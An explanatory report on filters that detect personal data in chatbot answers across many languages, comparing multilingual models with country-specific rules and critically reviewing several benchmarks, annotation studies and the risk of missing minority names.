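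A filter that chooses its rules by the language of the answer would look for nine-digit Polish mobile numbers in a Polish sentence and miss a British one. It would also miss a Polish identity number quoted in an English answer. The language of the text helps a filter recognise names and clues, but it is a poor guide to which country's numbers to expect.

Mixing can also happen within a phrase. In 我和Anna住在Leeds ("Anna and I live in Leeds"), there are no spaces between the Latin words and the Chinese characters, so a search for `\bAnna\b` fails for the same reason as the search for the phone number. Many people also write one language in the script of another. "Anna ka janm 03/04/1987 ko hua tha" is Hindi in Latin letters for "Anna was born on 03/04/1987". The clue word "janm" ("birth") is in neither an English list of clues nor a Hindi list in the usual script.

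An operator can run the number rules of every relevant country on every answer, whatever its language. This finds more numbers but creates more conflicts between types, since British mobile numbers and Polish identity numbers both have eleven digits. Rules can settle some of these conflicts. For example, the British mobile number 07700900142 is not a valid Polish identity number, because it would give a birth date of 9 October 2207 and its check digit would be wrong. If two readings are plausible, the filter needs to use the surrounding words, whatever language they are in.

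## One multilingual model or separate rules for each country

An operator whose chatbot answers in twenty languages can use one detector for all of them, or assemble patterns, prompts and training examples for each country. The argument for one model is that it can apply what it learns in one language to others. A network trained on text in many languages represents "was born on" and "urodziła się" in similar ways, so labelled English examples should also help it find birth dates in Polish. The operator also has only one system to install, test and update. The argument for separate rules is that English examples contain no Polish identity numbers, and people who know a country are the best judges of what its addresses and documents look like.

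A general-purpose language model is a third option. Vats and colleagues tested two, and both beat the smaller detectors overall across 25 languages, but such models cost more and take longer per answer.

People on both sides often confuse two claims. The first is that a single model can work in many languages if its developers train it on labelled examples in each. The second, much stronger claim is that the model can also work in a language without being trained on labelled examples in it, and few published tests check this.

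### Labels in German, tests in nine other languages

Baroud, Otto and colleagues (2026), in *MultiGraSCCo*, did check it. They took 63 German clinical texts with fictional names and had GPT-4.1 translate them into nine languages. The prompt told the model to replace people and places with local ones and to keep the tags around each personal detail. The researchers then trained a multilingual classifier on the German texts alone and tested it on the other languages. In further runs, they added some or all of the training sentences in the language of the test. The table gives F1 under a lenient rule that accepts partly overlapping spans, averaged over five runs:

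| Language of the test | German examples only | Plus a quarter of the local examples | Plus all local examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.798 | 0.843 | 0.867 |
| Italian | 0.790 | 0.855 | 0.879 |
| Polish | 0.788 | 0.841 | 0.874 |
| French | 0.768 | 0.833 | 0.863 |
| Russian | 0.742 | 0.839 | 0.867 |
| Arabic | 0.740 | 0.843 | 0.862 |
| Ukrainian | 0.724 | 0.841 | 0.867 |
| Persian | 0.720 | 0.827 | 0.865 |
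| Turkish | 0.718 | 0.830 | 0.867 |

Detection carries over between languages, since a model trained without Polish labels scored 0.788 in Polish. But adding just a quarter of the local examples, about as much text as ten of the 63 documents, closed between 62% and 84% of the gap to the last column. With all the local examples, Turkish did as well as English, which suggests that Turkish had scored lowest because it had too few examples rather than because it is harder.

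Detection transferred best between languages for names, dates and the other identifiers listed under HIPAA, the American health privacy law, with an F1 of 0.780 to 0.880 from German examples alone. Indirect details, such as a patient's family, appearance or time of treatment, scored only 0.618 to 0.739.

The design may favour both transfer between languages and local examples. The translations keep the content and order of the German originals, which probably makes transfer easier than it would be between notes by different doctors. Baroud and colleagues also split the data by sentence, so one patient's name could appear in both the training and the test sentences, which would exaggerate the value of local examples. The test sets are also small. The Arabic score from German examples had a standard deviation of 0.047 over the five runs, so the order of the languages in that column means little.

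### Three tests of Privacy Filter

In April 2026 OpenAI published three sets of results by language for Privacy Filter:

| Test texts | Languages | Result |
|---|---|---|
| PII-Masking-300k | Dutch, English, French, German, Italian, Spanish | F1 from 0.914 (Dutch) to 0.934 (English) |
| New synthetic texts in roughly the same format | 13 others | F1 from 0.758 (Hausa) to 0.933 (Portuguese) |
| Short synthetic texts with a clue just before the detail | English and 11 others | recall of 0.956 in English, and from 0.715 (Turkish) to 0.821 (Korean) elsewhere |

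Privacy Filter's recall varied between test sets even within one language, so these results can't be read as one scale with western European languages at the top. In Portuguese, its recall was 0.931 on the longer synthetic texts and 0.760 on the short ones, even though the short texts have a clue just before the detail, which should make it easier to find. For Mandarin Chinese, the two figures were 0.921 and 0.786. The model and the language stayed the same in each comparison, so the difference must come from the texts or the scoring.

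One likely cause is the mix of entity types. Privacy Filter misses far more addresses than email addresses, so a test with a larger share of addresses gives a lower overall score. The matching rules may differ too. The six scores on PII-Masking-300k average 0.926, which is also OpenAI's exact-span F1 for the whole test set, so they are probably exact-span scores too. OpenAI does not state the matching rule for the other two tests.

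Recall alone can also mislead. Korean had the highest recall after English on the short texts, but its precision was 0.651, so about a third of the marks were wrong. Its F1, which combines precision and recall, was 0.73, the lowest of the twelve languages. The English recall may also be overstated. OpenAI gives another figure, 0.863, for what seem to be the same texts, which would reduce the lead over Korean from 0.135 to 0.042.

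The results for the 13 additional languages don't show whether the model can work without labelled examples, because OpenAI describes these languages as less represented or not represented in its synthetic training data without saying which are which. The low score for Hausa, a major language of Nigeria and Niger, is better explained by a shortage of Hausa training text than by an unfamiliar script. Hausa mostly uses the Latin alphabet, while Japanese, which uses three non-Latin scripts, scored 0.881.

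### Twelve languages under one matching rule

*Meddies-PII* (September 2026) offers a cleaner comparison because it tests several detectors on twelve languages from one dataset, OpenPII 1.5M, and scores them all by exact match. The paper's own model is a token classifier trained on synthetic medical documents in 17 languages. GLiNER2 is a general extractor in the same family as GLiNER2-PII.

| Language | Meddies-PII model | Privacy Filter | GLiNER2 |
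|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 0.870 | 0.794 | 0.732 |
| Portuguese | 0.855 | 0.756 | 0.692 |
| English | 0.878 | 0.745 | 0.687 |
| French | 0.844 | 0.738 | 0.674 |
| German | 0.827 | 0.716 | 0.663 |
| Filipino | 0.848 | 0.667 | 0.690 |
| Indonesian | 0.848 | 0.664 | 0.688 |
| Malay | 0.839 | 0.640 | 0.692 |
| Vietnamese | 0.880 | 0.634 | 0.628 |
| Chinese | 0.816 | 0.572 | 0.453 |
| Korean | 0.739 | 0.554 | 0.322 |
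| Japanese | 0.750 | 0.549 | 0.366 |

All three models scored lowest in Chinese, Korean and Japanese. Some of that drop may be harmless, since exact-match scoring penalises a span with even one extra character, and boundaries are harder to place in these languages. From English to Korean, GLiNER2's score fell by 0.365, while the Meddies-PII model's fell by only 0.139.

The developers trained their model on all twelve of these languages, with at least about 42,000 documents in each. Its scores therefore support the claim that one model can serve many languages, but they don't show how well it would work in a language with no training examples. The developers also ran the comparison themselves, using only synthetic text.

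The choice of dataset can affect a model's score more than the language does. Privacy Filter's F1 for German was 0.926 on PII-Masking-300k and 0.716 on the newer OpenPII 1.5M, although AI4Privacy published both datasets. That gap of 0.21 is larger than the 0.167 gap between German and Japanese within OpenPII. The two tests also map labels differently, so differences in the texts may explain only part of the gap between datasets.

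### Patterns for each country

The best evidence for separate rules comes from Rajgarhia and colleagues, who added national patterns and prompts to GPT-4o in their RECAP system. Their F1 scores from October 2025 count exact spans on expert-written texts with made-up details:

| Country and language | Named-entity model | GPT-4o alone | RECAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium (Dutch) | 0.284 | 0.617 | 0.834 |
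| Singapore (Chinese) | 0.249 | 0.687 | 0.758 |
| Finland (Finnish) | 0.330 | 0.653 | 0.730 |
| Sweden (Swedish) | 0.689 | 0.512 | 0.703 |
| India (Hindi) | 0.209 | 0.641 | 0.696 |
| China (Chinese) | 0.302 | 0.654 | 0.680 |
| Norway (Norwegian) | 0.312 | 0.604 | 0.660 |
| Brazil (Portuguese) | 0.244 | 0.508 | 0.659 |
| Netherlands (Dutch) | 0.263 | 0.508 | 0.625 |
| Portugal (Portuguese) | 0.244 | 0.385 | 0.615 |
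| Poland (Polish) | 0.261 | 0.487 | 0.602 |
| Vietnam (Vietnamese) | 0.694 | 0.481 | 0.571 |
| United Arab Emirates (Arabic) | 0.309 | 0.531 | 0.567 |

RECAP had a higher F1 score than GPT-4o alone in every country, with margins from 0.026 in China to 0.230 in Portugal. The patterns account for only part of this improvement, because RECAP also uses GPT-4o to check some of its results. Those checks mattered most where patterns conflicted. In Sweden, the later steps raised F1 from 0.396 to 0.703, while in Belgium they changed almost nothing.

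Rajgarhia and colleagues single out Polish as a success, with scores of 0.26 for the named-entity model, 0.49 for GPT-4o and 0.60 for RECAP. But GPT-4o and RECAP were probably not tested on the same set, which weakens the comparison. The counts behind GPT-4o's Polish score add up to 354 true details, while those behind RECAP's add up to 640. Elsewhere the totals agree or nearly agree. The named-entity model also has exactly the same counts for Brazil and Portugal, which suggests a copying error or pooled data.

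The named-entity models for Sweden and Vietnam were each built for one language, and they scored more than twice as high as the multilingual models used in the other countries. The Vietnamese model also scored higher than RECAP, but its score covers only 242 details, compared with RECAP's 2,250, because it has only a few entity types. This weakens the case for local models, since a high score on names and places shows little about a detector's ability to find Vietnamese identity numbers.

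Detection scores can differ as much between countries that share a language as between countries that do not. RECAP scored 0.834 on Belgian Dutch and 0.625 on Dutch from the Netherlands. That fits the view that formats vary by country, but the Belgian set has only 45 texts, so a few easy documents could have produced much of the difference.

### Annotators for each country

Separate rules and examples also need people who can write and check them. Meena and colleagues recruited annotators for 13 locales and about 336 locale-specific types of personal data. They measured how well the annotators' labels matched those of expert reviewers in type, number and order.

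In a small pilot, annotators' recall was 0.80 for Arabic, 0.106 for Brazilian Portuguese and 0.022 for European Portuguese. After they received training, more examples and clearer guidelines, recall rose above 0.95 for all three. The low pilot scores were probably not due to the language. Annotators had to learn the label policy, and many of their mistakes involved similar types, such as a card's security code and a PIN. They still confused card numbers with bank account numbers in the final phase.

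This supports the demand for local annotators, but a native speaker without training may produce labels that are useless for measuring a detector. The work is also expensive to repeat for every country. At least two people labelled each text, and expert reviewers checked only 10% to 15% of the final data because of the cost.

### OpamiBench: long English contracts and 38 other languages

Most of the results so far suggest that detectors perform best in English. Constantin (2026) reports an exception in *Opami founder says ‘your business is none of AI’s business’*. On 2 December the Lisbon startup Opami launched a detector, Opami Protect, and a test set, OpamiBench Multi, which has 1,558 documents in 39 languages and 36,595 labelled details. A detail counts as hidden only if the detector masks all of it.

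| Detector | Share of details hidden |
|---|---|
| Opami Protect | 91.7% |
| GLiNER2-PII | 68.1% |
| Google Cloud DLP | 40.5% |
| Privacy Filter | 36.1% |
| Presidio | 31.4% |

Opami Protect hid 96.3% of the personal details in languages other than English. According to its founder, Greg Stoos, most of what it missed was in long English legal texts. One model can evidently cover many languages without performing best in English.

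The type of document is a more likely cause than the language. On another test, PII Arena, the same model hid 97.7% of the details in the English version and 94.9% in the multilingual one. A long contract may define a person once and then refer to them in several other ways, and the clue that explains a number can be many pages away from it. An operator who tested only short English messages would miss this weakness.

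Stoos built the model and ran all these tests himself, and he told Constantin that nobody outside the company had run the benchmark before the launch. Opami has since published the test data, the scoring program and the raw output, so anyone can repeat the tests. No independent rerun appears to have come out in the first days after the launch. Until one does, the ranking is best treated as a vendor's claim.

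The figures also ignore false alarms, so a detector that masked every word would score 100%. They depend on which labels are switched on. Presidio's score rose from 31.4% to 36.4% when Opami switched on organisation names, which many operators would not count as personal data. There are about 40 documents per language on average, so scores for single languages could easily shift by several points in a new sample.

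GLiNER2-PII's second place is modest evidence that detection transfers across languages. Zaratiana and colleagues trained it on synthetic examples in only seven western European languages, yet it hid far more personal data across the 39 than Google's commercial service did. The total does not show how much of the data it hid was in languages outside the seven.

### Translated texts and typical names

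Few test sets contain text written by people in each country. Developers usually translate a set from one language or generate new text with a language model, and both methods can hide the problems that local rules are meant to solve.

*DialogPII* (June 2026) is unusually frank about these problems. Its researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro translate English conversations into ten languages and move them to local cities, so a call set in London might take place in Berlin. Reviewers then rated and corrected the results. They gave grammar and spelling 4.5 out of 5 but the variety of names and other details only 3.5, because the same surnames, hospitals and districts kept coming back. If a surname occurs in both training and test conversations, a detector can score well by memorising it.

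Addresses and times often followed English conventions. A Polish test that puts the house number before the street checks whether a detector can find English-style addresses written in Polish. Some labeled spans also followed English conventions. In Finnish, "Annalla" is "Anna" with an ending, and it can mean "at Anna's" or that Anna has something. If the label covers only "Anna", a detector that sensibly marks the whole word fails an exact match.

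The reviewers fixed many such faults, changing on average 9.2% of the Hindi text and 0.6% of the Portuguese. This difference is hard to interpret because Gemini may have written better Portuguese, or the Portuguese reviewer may have been more lenient. Some conversations had only one reviewer, so their corrections can't be compared with a second reviewer's.

These problems can occur even in highly rated translations. Medical professionals gave the translations by Baroud and colleagues an average of 6.39 out of 7 for adapting names and places, but one Polish text mentioned a pupil in the 13th grade, which Polish schools do not have. GPT-4.1 had also corrected the typing errors and spelled out the abbreviations before translating, so the test lacks two common features of real medical notes.

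Made-up details cause problems even when the sentences around them are natural. Meena and colleagues generated theirs with Faker and Mimesis, two programs that produce names, addresses and numbers for a chosen country, and added their own local rules. The name lists in such programs favour typical names. "Anna Kowalska" is an example, because Poles use the surname Kowalski much as English speakers use Smith. A detector that finds that name may still miss "Bożena Dzięgielewska". A list of typical Polish names is also likely to leave out the Vietnamese and Ukrainian names of many people who live in Warsaw.

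An operator can reduce these problems by asking a few people in each country to write short texts from scratch, with personal details in the forms they normally use. Even fifty texts per country would show that a detector misses every local phone number, though fifty is too few to compare two good detectors.

### Names that detectors miss more often

A detector can score well in a language overall and still protect some of that language's speakers much less than others. OpenAI warns that Privacy Filter may miss uncommon names, regional naming conventions and initials, and that it is more likely to miss or only partly mark names underrepresented in its training data. OpenAI gives no figures by ethnic group, so the size of the difference is not clear from the warning.

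An overall score can conceal a large gap. Suppose a test set has 10,000 names, of which 9,500 are common in the training data and 500 belong to a minority. If the detector finds 98% of the common names and 70% of the others, its overall recall is:

(9,500 × 0.98 + 500 × 0.70) / 10,000 = 0.966

The detector misses 2% of the majority's names and 30% of the minority's, so a person from the minority is 15 times as likely to have their name exposed. Its overall recall is still 0.966, which would satisfy most buyers.

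A tester can measure such a gap fairly by putting names from each group into the same sentences, such as "[NAME] can be reached on 07700 900142". Any difference in recall must then come from the names. Each group needs many names, because a single name that is also an ordinary word can distort the result. It also helps to compare equally rare names. Otherwise a tester may attribute to ethnicity an error that affects every unusual name, including those of the majority.

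Tests suggest that rarity and ambiguity alone can greatly affect how often language models miss names. In the AmBench study, GPT-5 missed names that resemble other words far more often than common American first names, and newer Gemini models missed far fewer of those difficult names. Newer models may therefore also narrow the gap between ethnic groups, but AmBench did not sort names by group, so its results cannot confirm this.

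Separate rules for each country can still miss names from elsewhere, because people keep their names when they move. A British list of surnames might well omit Kowalska, and a filter using that list would then protect a woman of that name in Leeds less well than her neighbours. The operator could add Polish names to the British rules, but would have to do the same for every other community in the city. A multilingual model has an advantage if it has learned Polish names from Polish text and can recognise them in English sentences. The operator can check this by testing the model on the same English sentences with names from each community its chatbot serves.
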